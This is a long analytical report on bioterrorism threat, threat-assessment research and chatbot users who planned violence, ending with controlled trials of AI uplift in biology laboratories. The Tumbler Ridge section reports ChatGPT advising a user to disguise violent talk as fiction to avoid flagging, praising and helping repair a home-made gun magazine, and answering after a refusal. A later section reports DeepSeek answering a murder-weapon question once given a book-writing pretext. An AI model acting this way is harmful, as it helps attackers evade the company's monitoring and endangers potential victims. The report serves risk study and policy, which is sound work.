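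The group found two people, but neither was quite what it needed. A Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate collected scientific papers in Europe and tried to obtain cultures, but was unwilling to do the laboratory work. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences, had run a company that tested blood and urine for drugs. The 9/11 Commission reported that he spent several months in 2001 trying to cultivate anthrax near Kandahar, Afghanistan. According to Leitenberg, he never obtained a strain that causes disease. American and allied forces overran the site that December, and Sufaat was in a Malaysian prison by the end of the month.

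American officials gave very different accounts of how far this effort had got. In February 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told the Senate that bin Laden was "pursuing" a sophisticated biological weapons research programme. A year later he said that bin Laden "has a sophisticated biological weapons capability". The Robb-Silberman commission's 2005 report, which condemned the estimates on Iraq, found that analysts had underestimated al-Qaeda's programme. It cited two sites with commercial equipment and reports that the group had isolated cultures of an unnamed "Agent X", probably anthrax, but noted doubts about the reliability of those reports. Leitenberg, who had only declassified papers to work from, found no such success in them. The public record cannot settle which account is right, but neither describes al-Qaeda producing a usable weapon.

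In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. Leitenberg's later chapter, *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, describes the material as the work of a professional. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sender. He was a scientist who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute for 27 years, 20 of them with anthrax. Ivins had died the month before, so no court tested the evidence against him.

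Bin Laden regarded acquiring such weapons as a religious duty, according to Tenet, but his people could not make one. Ivins, who was the attacker if the FBI was right, had the skill, the organism and a secure laboratory, but had announced no wish to attack anyone. Watching for hostile declarations would therefore have picked out al-Qaeda and missed Ivins, while watching for skill would have picked him out along with all his colleagues, nearly all of them harmless. Ivins also needed no outside advice, whereas al-Qaeda needed enough help to replace a trained specialist and produce a strain.

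### The charge of exaggeration

The 2001 anthrax letters led Congress to appropriate almost $30 billion against bioterrorism within four years, and $64 billion by 2009. In January 2005 the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, called biological attack the greatest existential threat in the world and predicted that one was "inevitable" within ten years.

Leitenberg attacked this whole way of talking in a 2005 study. His central charge, as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, was that the danger of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. He offered several kinds of evidence.

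Leitenberg began with five databases that together covered nearly the whole twentieth century. They showed very few real chemical or biological incidents and a great many hoaxes, which some analysts had counted as biological events. One database listed a single death from chemical or biological terrorism in the United States between 1900 and 2000. Leitenberg also drew on two books with 28 case studies of groups and individuals said to have made or used chemical or biological weapons. Several of the most cited cases had never happened. Some of the others involved ricin, a plant poison, but the only terrorist group in those studies known to have grown a pathogen was the Rajneesh cult, which contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella in 1984.

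Some false alarms were still repeated after they had been disproved. After British police arrested a group in London, a field test seemed to detect ricin in their flat. The government's defence laboratory ran 20 more tests within two days and found none, but a member of its staff mistakenly told the police and the press that there were traces. In February 2005 a United Nations group was still reporting to the Security Council that an al-Qaeda cell in Britain had come close to an attack.

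Official exercises made matters worse by assuming disaster. In *Dark Winter*, a smallpox exercise held in June 2001, the designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, although the historical average is three. In the third round of infection, one initial case leads to 1,000 new cases at the higher rate and 27 at the lower, so the officials taking part had little chance of containing the outbreak. Leitenberg reports that the scenario influenced Vice President Cheney. The designers of such exercises also gave terrorists weapons that state programmes had struggled for years to make, without asking how the terrorists would obtain them.

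This evidence supports "systematically" better than "deliberately". The errors nearly all ran in the same direction, and people whose budgets depended on the threat had a reason not to correct them. It is much harder to show that officials knew the claims were wrong. The most suspicious example is Cheney's claim, in a debate in October 2004, that terrorists had been developing ricin at a camp in northern Iraq. American troops had overrun the camp the year before, and tests there had found no ricin. Even in this case, Leitenberg wrote that the statement was "either ignorance or fabrication", without choosing between them.

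### What a quiet record can prove

Critics replied that counting past attacks is the wrong way to judge a rare catastrophe. In "Bioweapons", a review of Leitenberg's previous book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Alan Pearson agreed that a major biological attack was unlikely and that most public assessments assumed one would happen. But he thought Leitenberg neglected the consequences of an attack and drew on too little data to detect a trend. The probability, he wrote, "is not zero, and it may be greater than he thinks". Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless.

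Arithmetic supports the critics up to a point. Suppose that no terrorist causes mass deaths with a biological weapon for 30 years:

| True chance of such an attack per year | Probability of 30 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 4% |

A record without major attacks is strong evidence against a 10% annual risk, but it barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, even though expected deaths would be ten times higher at 1%.

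A 1% chance each year of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100,000 people would amount to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, which doesn't support the claim that bioterrorism was the greatest threat in the world. Influenza killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year between 1977 and 1999, according to figures Leitenberg cites, yet the US government planned to spend about fifteen times as much on biodefence research as on influenza research in 2006. Expected deaths alone would justify those priorities only if an attack were far deadlier or much more likely.

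A different objection is that the risk might be rising. Gerald Epstein, a security analyst, told Congress in February 2005 that biotechnology was spreading so fast that it would "inevitably" bring biological weapons within terrorists' reach. He argued that defences that take years to build should therefore not wait for evidence that terrorists have the weapons. Leitenberg answered that this might take much longer than several years, and that experts had been predicting it for almost two decades. Pearson found that reply too brief. Leitenberg's argument is fair against anyone who gives a date, but it doesn't show whether the next technology will bring the weapons within terrorists' reach.

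### The forecast for 2013

In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, created by Congress, predicted in *World at Risk* that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The commissioners had deliberated for six months and interviewed more than 250 officials and experts, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. ASIS International's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reported that several specialists at a counterterrorism conference doubted that the risk was so high.

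Between the commission's forecast and the end of 2013, no terrorist group used a nuclear weapon or killed large numbers of people with a biological one. In 2013 people in the United States mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and other officials, but nobody died. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus that August, but the United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government. The forecast was correct only under a very loose definition of a weapon of mass destruction. American prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using such a weapon because the term in federal law covers ordinary bombs, but the commission clearly did not mean those.

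One missed forecast is weak evidence about the forecasters. If the commission meant a probability of 55%, it gave a 45% chance of no such attack in the five years. A sceptic who put the probability of an attack at 5% gave that outcome a 95% chance, so the outcome favours the sceptic by about two to one. The forecast was also conditional, so the commission could argue that the world had acted. But the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) restated the forecast with the same condition in January 2010. Nobody had specified what decisive action would look like, so the forecast could hardly be proved wrong.

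There was already a better reason to doubt the commission's forecast in 2008. The commission accepted the intelligence agencies' view that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary", so it expected them to succeed within five years only by assuming that some group would improve quickly or recruit the right people.

### Why the groups failed

Kathleen Vogel of Cornell University and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University developed the main explanation of why such improvement is slow. In a 2013 talk that Patel wrote up, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge, which can be written down, and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it, so they mistake a published method for a capability.

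Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, also considered the organisation in which scientists work. She studied the American and Soviet programmes and the smaller ones of South Africa and Aum, and concluded that a group can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. Success also depends on how managers divide the work and whether people with different skills can learn from one another, which secrecy makes harder. In her later book of the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that such programmes rarely deliver what their sponsors expect, however large the investment.

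Aum fits this description well. Its leaders did the key work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from other members' skills. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, which may help explain why the cult kept releasing a liquid that had not harmed a mouse.

Yet the same Aum leaders, with the same habits, produced sarin, so poor organisation can't be the whole reason the biological programme failed. The practical skill needed to work with bacteria must explain much of the failure, but the evidence for this is also incomplete. Both Aum and al-Qaeda seem to have failed to obtain a dangerous strain, so neither really tested whether its people could have done the rest. Bleek's view that Aum would have run into trouble at a later stage is plausible but untested.

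More reading matter would have done little for al-Qaeda, whose members left behind 11 books and 21 scientific papers at a camp near Kandahar. An adviser who answers questions offers more than papers do, because the adviser can tell a virologist what a bacteriologist would know and suggest why an attempt went wrong. That is close to the specialist al-Zawahiri was looking for. Secrecy would also hinder a group less if it could consult a machine, because it would have less need to recruit an outsider who might refuse or inform on it.

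An attacker with AI advice would still have to obtain a strain and practise the work, though the advice might reduce the number of failed attempts before practice pays off. Advice also helps little when leaders ignore bad news. In a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI does not overcome the knowledge barrier, because new tools require new expertise. This is more convincing for specialised laboratory software than for a chatbot that anyone can talk to, and the models have improved a great deal since January 2024.

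The effect also depends on how the help is spread across the task. Leitenberg counts five things that a group must master to make and use a biological weapon. If a group had an independent 50% chance of mastering each, it would succeed at all five about 3% of the time. Perfect advice on one would raise that to 6%, while modest advice that raised every chance to 70% would raise it to 17%. But if the group had only a 1% chance of obtaining the organism and advice could not improve it, raising the other four chances from 50% to 70% would increase its overall chance from about 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 400.

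## What a stated intention to attack tells us

Terrorist groups seeking biological weapons are so rare that nobody can work out how often their stated intentions lead to an attack. Attacks by individuals with guns or knives are far more common, and researchers have studied what the attackers said and did beforehand.

### Making a threat and posing one

The US Secret Service, which guards the president, distinguishes people who make threats from people who pose them. Someone makes a threat by saying they will do harm, and poses one by wanting to attack and acquiring the ability to do it, whether or not they say so.

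The main evidence for treating making a threat and posing one as separate things is a US Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. Researchers collected court and mental health records on them and interviewed 24. Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, report that none of the 43 who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target first. Of all 83, fewer than one in ten had directly threatened the target or warned the police. But about two-thirds had said or written something suggesting that they were considering an attack, usually to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

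The 83 people in the study had no common profile. They were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college, and few had been arrested for violence. But most had prepared by doing several of the things an attack requires: choosing a target, finding out where that person will be, getting a weapon and looking at the security. The idea of attacking typically grew over weeks, months or years. *Assassination in the United States* (1999), the journal article on the same study, concludes that every case was the end of an understandable, and often discernible, process of thinking and action.

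Finding no threats in a sample of 43 doesn't show that such attackers never threaten their targets. If 7% of them did, a sample that size would contain none about one time in twenty. The sample also leaves out people stopped early. Fein and Vossekuil note that a prompt response to a threatening letter may have prevented many attacks, so threats may be more dangerous than the figure suggests.

The finding may not apply to other victims either. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, point out that a direct threat predicts violence better the closer the relationship between the threatener and the target, so a threat to a former girlfriend is a better predictor than one to a president. In one study they cite, most of the adolescents who committed mass murder had threatened their targets.

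### Leakage

When a would-be attacker tells a third party about an intention to harm someone, threat assessors call it leakage. Meloy and O'Toole count diaries, videos and internet posts as well as conversations. They collected these rates from earlier studies:

| Cases studied | Number | Share with some warning to others |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers of US public figures, and people who came close | 83 | 63% |
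| Adult mass murderers | 30 | 67% |
| Adolescent mass murderers | 34 | 58% |
| School shootings | 37 | 81% |

The studies define leakage differently, and none has a comparison group. They show how often attackers leak, but a police officer or a chatbot company needs to know how often people who leak go on to attack.

In 1966 Charles Whitman told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about going up the campus tower in Austin, Texas, and shooting people with a deer rifle. Five months later he did it and killed 14. The psychiatrist said afterwards that his students often made violent remarks of this kind. If so, he could not have known from the remark alone which student to worry about. Whitman had also told him that he had twice beaten his wife, which presumably fewer students said.

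Leakage prevents attacks when the listener acts on it. CNA's *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026) describes a would-be attacker, obsessed with school shootings, who told a fellow hospital patient about an incriminating document. The other patient reported him to the police, which prevented the attack.

A friend who hears someone talk of an attack often knows whether the speaker owns a gun, makes this sort of joke every week or has just lost a job. A chatbot company knows little of this, though it has an exact record of the words, and some users may be more candid with a machine than with anyone they know. The company also receives messages from far more people than any psychiatrist does.

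### Why most flagged users are harmless

Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 100 of them are really planning an attack. The company builds a detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. It flags 90 planners and about 1,000 harmless people, so the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

Suppose a flag raises the chance that a user is planning an attack from one in a million to about one in twelve, which would take a remarkably good detector. Most flagged users would still be harmless because so few users plan attacks.

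The result depends heavily on the rate of false flags:

| Harmless users wrongly flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 47% |

Catching more of the planners hardly changes it. A detector that caught all 100 would raise the share from 8% to 9%.

An 8% chance that a flagged person is planning an attack is no reason to ignore the flag. If police visited everyone on the list, they would make about 11 unnecessary visits for each planner they reached. If a visit to a planner prevented the attack one time in four, police would make about 44 unnecessary visits for each attack they stopped. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting if the visits were polite conversations, but they might not if armed officers came to the door, or if distressed people stopped confiding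 in anything that might report them.

OpenAI has given similar reasons for reporting sparingly. In a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said unannounced police visits can be distressing and that reporting raises privacy concerns. Its threshold for calling the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

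### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for doing so (Mother Jones, 2026), and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that, based on what it could see at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

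She soon moved to a second account. The main source for what happened there is Mother Jones, whose reporter reviewed material from her chat history. The magazine reported that ChatGPT advised her to present violent talk as fictional or hypothetical so that OpenAI would not flag her again. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine's September report on the chats did not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

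In September 2025, she asked ChatGPT how to test a magazine in her gun. A week later, she uploaded a photo of a magazine she had 3D-printed, with "JESS" printed along its side, and wrote that it held 35 rounds. ChatGPT called it "super cute". About six weeks later, she reported that a part failed when the magazine was full. ChatGPT explained the likely cause and offered to work out a replacement. In December, she asked about materials for a rifle accessory. ChatGPT refused, citing safety, but answered when she tried again.

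Over the same months, she used ChatGPT to discuss explosives and suicide methods and to write stories about mass shootings. One story included an estimate of how many people a gunman might hit.

On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and 11-year-old brother dead at home, drove to the local secondary school, killed five pupils and a member of staff, and then killed herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

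The first account showed hostile intent. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* relays the magazine's claim that OpenAI banned the account over an attack scenario set in a famous real shopping mall. Nothing made public shows that the shooter discussed her own weapons there. The second account showed a gun, a home-made ammunition magazine and repeated efforts to improve her equipment, but the violence appeared as fiction. The two accounts together would have been very hard to dismiss, even though either one could have belonged to someone harmless. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports, however, that OpenAI found the second account only after police had named her.

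A rule that requires an imminent risk has a serious weakness. Fein and Vossekuil found that the idea of an attack can take weeks, months or even years to develop, so a reviewer who reads an account early may well find no attack about to happen. If the company then bans the account, it won't see the user's later messages unless it recognises the same person elsewhere. A threat assessment team would keep the case open and check whether the person was acquiring the means to attack.

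No one knows whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. Officers had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, so they knew the shooter's history and could have asked whether anyone in the house had guns. OpenAI knew what she had been writing, and a referral would at least have let the police consider that alongside what they already knew.

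It is even less clear how much uplift ChatGPT gave her. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a resident of Washington State on suspicion of conspiring with her, allegedly by giving her advice and money in the six months before the attack. That person has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, she also had a human adviser, and the chats don't show what she would have managed without ChatGPT.

### Reporting more users

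After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the company admitted it would have passed her messages to the police under its newer policies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry", according to DW.

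Some Canadian critics of OpenAI don't want companies to report more cases to police. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues that companies should instead be open about how they handle such cases. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the privacy advocate Sharon Polsky questions how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

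Companies now have strong reasons to report more users to the police, whichever side is right. According to The New York Times (2026), victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors of the shooting filed 30 in one week that September. A harmless user who gets an unnecessary police visit is much less likely to sue. A lower threshold for reporting will catch more people who are planning attacks, but it will also tend to reduce the share of reports that involve a real threat.

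Two arrests in the autumn of 2026 show how little outsiders can tell from a report that leads to an arrest. In one case, an AI company told the FBI about a user in Hungary who had made violent threats to its chatbot, and the FBI alerted the Hungarian police in mid-September. According to the police account published by Infostart, the user, a minor, allegedly said that there would soon be a "mass atrocity" and discussed preparations and suitable weapons with the chatbot. Police arrested the minor at home and seized a phone and a computer. No court has tested these allegations.

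Police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man on 18 October after Interpol flagged his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that he allegedly said he would shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. Prosecutors told the court that he intended to start murdering people. His lawyer said that the messages were a stress-induced outburst that began when he tried to get help with an ear infection, and that "there was no weight behind" them. The court remanded him in custody for a mental health assessment.

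The man is charged with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend. Prosecutors could prove that without showing that he had a gun or any way of getting one, because the offence consists of making a threat. Singh mentions no weapon, purchase or practice. Police who receive a threat to kill children that day cannot wait for better evidence, so the lack of it doesn't make the arrest a mistake. But if he is never able to carry out the threat, nobody will learn whether he would have, and the same applies in Hungary. A company therefore can't judge how accurate its reports are from arrests unless investigators also find out what each person had prepared.

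### When the stated purpose is innocent

People who intend to attack also lie to hide it. In October 2025, 18-year-old Tristan Roberts murdered his mother, Angela Shellis, in north Wales. The most detailed account of his chatbot use is a court summary by the entertainment site Bored Panda, so its finer details deserve some caution. The prosecutor told the court that Roberts had asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek which of two weapons was better for murder. It refused, but answered after he said he was writing a book about serial killers. Roberts pleaded guilty, and in March 2026 the judge imposed a minimum of 22 and a half years in prison.

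It is easy to claim to be writing a book, and most people who do are probably telling the truth, since crime writers far outnumber murderers who consult chatbots. But if murderers make the claim as readily as writers do, it doesn't help a company tell them apart. The timing of the claim is more helpful. Roberts mentioned the book only after the chatbot had refused him, and Van Rootselaar also recast a request as hypothetical after a refusal. Honest writers rephrase refused questions too, so reframing a request after a refusal is a reason to look at the rest of the conversation before answering.

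A company can avoid much of the problem by asking how much an answer would help someone who was lying about their purpose. Roberts was choosing between ordinary household objects, so the advice is unlikely to have made him much more capable of killing. If an answer would substantially help a murderer, a chatbot shouldn't give it just because the user claims to be writing a novel. The answer Roberts got matters less as uplift than as a sign that nobody had noticed what he was asking for.

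The better signs were outside the chat. Roberts had been in court over a knife offence weeks before the murder. He waited until he turned 18, when he could legally buy the weapons he wanted, then bought axes, hammers and knives. He also posted violent messages about women on Discord, a messaging platform.

### Signs of capability

Purchases are more informative than words because they cost money and directly increase what a person can do. But hobbyists, hunters and carpenters buy the same things. Practice is ambiguous for the same reason. In September 2008 Finnish police interviewed Matti Saari, a student, about videos of himself firing a gun at a shooting range. He had a licence and had broken no law, so they let him keep the gun, and the next day he killed ten people at his school. His half-sister had heard a threat months earlier, when he told her that maybe he should go to his school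 and start shooting, but she thought he was joking.

A failed attempt shows that the person has moved from talking to trying and has learned something, though it can also make them look harmless, as Aum's early releases did. When Van Rootselaar asked about the part that had failed, she revealed a limit on her capability and her determination to overcome it.

Specific questions are useful for a similar reason. A novelist might ask whether guns jam, but someone who asks why his gun jammed last night probably has one. Questions about a particular building's opening hours, or about a fault in something the user has already made, suggest that the user has begun to act on a plan.

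Each of these signs is common among harmless people, but few harmless people combine them with talk of killing. Suppose that 60% of the planners and 2% of the others among the 1,090 flagged users in the earlier example also mention getting a weapon. A reviewer who selected the users who mention it would have 74 people, of whom 54 (73%) were planners. The reviewer would miss the other 36 planners, who hadn't mentioned getting a weapon, so the remaining flagged users would still need some follow-up.

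Meloy and O'Toole list eight warning behaviours, including preparation, fixation on a target and a first act of violence. They consider a direct threat arguably the least important of the eight. The Secret Service takes a similar approach today. Its officials told CBS News that agents look for patterns such as stalking and growing grievances, and don't wait for a direct threat before opening a case, according to SAN's *The Secret Service has a new problem*.

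How much weight an investigator should give capability depends on the attack. Few of the 83 people in the Secret Service study had formal weapons training, and they didn't need it. Once someone who talks of shooting strangers has a gun, the main uncertainty is whether he means it. Someone who talks of starting an epidemic almost certainly can't do it yet, however sincere he is. The investigator should therefore find out whether he has laboratory experience, a dangerous organism or a helper who can supply what he lacks.

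## Controlled trials in biology

A person who wants to start an epidemic but can't grow or handle a pathogen would become far more dangerous if a chatbot could teach them how. Researchers have tested this by giving AI to some people but not others. On written biology questions, people with AI gave several times as many correct answers as people without it. In the only large laboratory trial, four people finished the main tasks with AI and five did so without it.

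### Written tests and the first trials

AI companies first looked for biological danger with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports scores of 43.8% for the best model and 22.1% for the virologists.

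When models still scored below experts on knowledge tests, their low scores were fairly good evidence that they couldn't replace an expert. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model that answers an expert's question correctly may still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

The first sizeable trials with people date from 2024. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. RAND had small teams plan mock biological attacks with or without a chatbot. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant, and that RAND found no significant difference in how workable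 the plans were. Both trials used models that are now long obsolete, and both marked only written answers, so neither could show whether anyone could carry out the practical work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could spend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

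All participants had a four-hour lesson in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet. The other 77 also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

The participants attempted five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus were the core tasks, because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so completing all five did not produce anything dangerous. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could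 try as often as they liked.

Before the trial began, the team publicly registered its main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The trial had five tasks and many intermediate steps, so without pre-registration the researchers could have searched the results for whichever comparison looked most interesting. The team did lower the pass mark for virus production after the laboratory work had ended, and it replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before the analysts knew who had used AI, so it could not have chosen them to favour one group.

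The participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who assessed their work did not, a precaution called blinding. Two couriers collected samples labelled only with a code, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. Without blinding, an assessor who expected AI to help might judge its users' borderline results more favourably.

The team blocked the internet group's access to chatbots and to AI-written answers in search engines. In an exit survey, four of the 76 admitted to using AI at least once during the study, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

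One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, which might welcome a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues write that the funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Blinding and pre-registration protect against bias better than that assurance does, because they would have made it hard to skew the result without being detected.

### Four completions against five

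Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

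The interval is so wide because it depends on nine people. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's test of statistical significance, a success rate more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

The team had expected many more successes. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters also expected a clear gain. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them here would raise the success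 rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. Reaching 80% power to detect that increase would take more than 300 people in each group.

The trial did provide good evidence against a very large effect. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, and the team had planned for a gain of 21.6 points. METR reports that the result surprised most specialists and that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk. Lowering them was reasonable for anyone who had expected a gain of 15 or 20 points, but someone who had expected five points learned very little from the trial.

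Whether this result meets Vaccaro and colleagues' standard for claiming safety depends on the limit set beforehand. The trial would have met a limit of a 10-point gain but not one of 5 points. The team designed the trial to detect a benefit, not to test such a limit, so companies that want to cite the result as reassurance should first say how large a gain they would tolerate.

### Individual tasks and steps

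More people completed the individual tasks, so the results there are somewhat more informative:

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
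| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the task of growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among the 128 who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). The first result is more reliable because people may drop out for reasons related to whether they had AI, and excluding them can undo the balance that random assignment created. The team also tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 19% of the time.

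Hong and colleagues also tracked how far each person got. At 21 of 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had got that far; the exception was the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead at 16. These leads are weaker evidence than the same number of independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A group in which more people start a task will therefore tend to lead at every later step. A statistical analysis that allowed for this order put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

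Hong and colleagues fitted a single model to all five tasks. They assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so that the result on one task informs the estimate for another, and they allowed for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and an 85.5% probability that AI raises the success rate.

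The 1.42 is the best single figure for uplift at the bench, but the team chose this analysis after the main result was known, and it extrapolates from five tasks to a hypothetical sixth. It also describes a single task, while an attacker has to complete all of them. For completing the three core tasks together, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would mean one or two more successes among 77 people.

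Differences between people probably mattered as much as access to AI. Only 14 of the 76 people in the internet group assembled the DNA, but at least five of the nine who produced the virus also assembled it, which suggests that a few able participants did well at everything. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of growing the cells, and having AI multiplied the odds by about 1.8. An average over all novices is therefore a poor guide to the most able, who would be the most dangerous if they wanted to do harm. The team found no sign that AI helped them more than others, but could check this only for growing cells.

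### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller bench trial at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a more favourable result for AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task, which took about three days, was to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

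Even if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues give totals after a second attempt of four out of five with AI and three out of five without it, but they describe only one additional success in the internet group, which would bring that group's total to two. They also had an expert help anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

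The pilot was more useful for what its observers saw. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials of this kind should give up on statistical significance and concentrate on observing in detail how AI helps. Observation is the better way to find out where novices go wrong, and it could help a company decide which kind of answer to restrict, but it can't establish whether the risk has doubled. The researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for improvement. However, the larger trial showed that when almost nobody succeeds, a trial can detect a dramatic effect but will usually miss a moderate one.

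### Larger gains on paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer design and coding tasks. They usually did one task each, and each person worked under only one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

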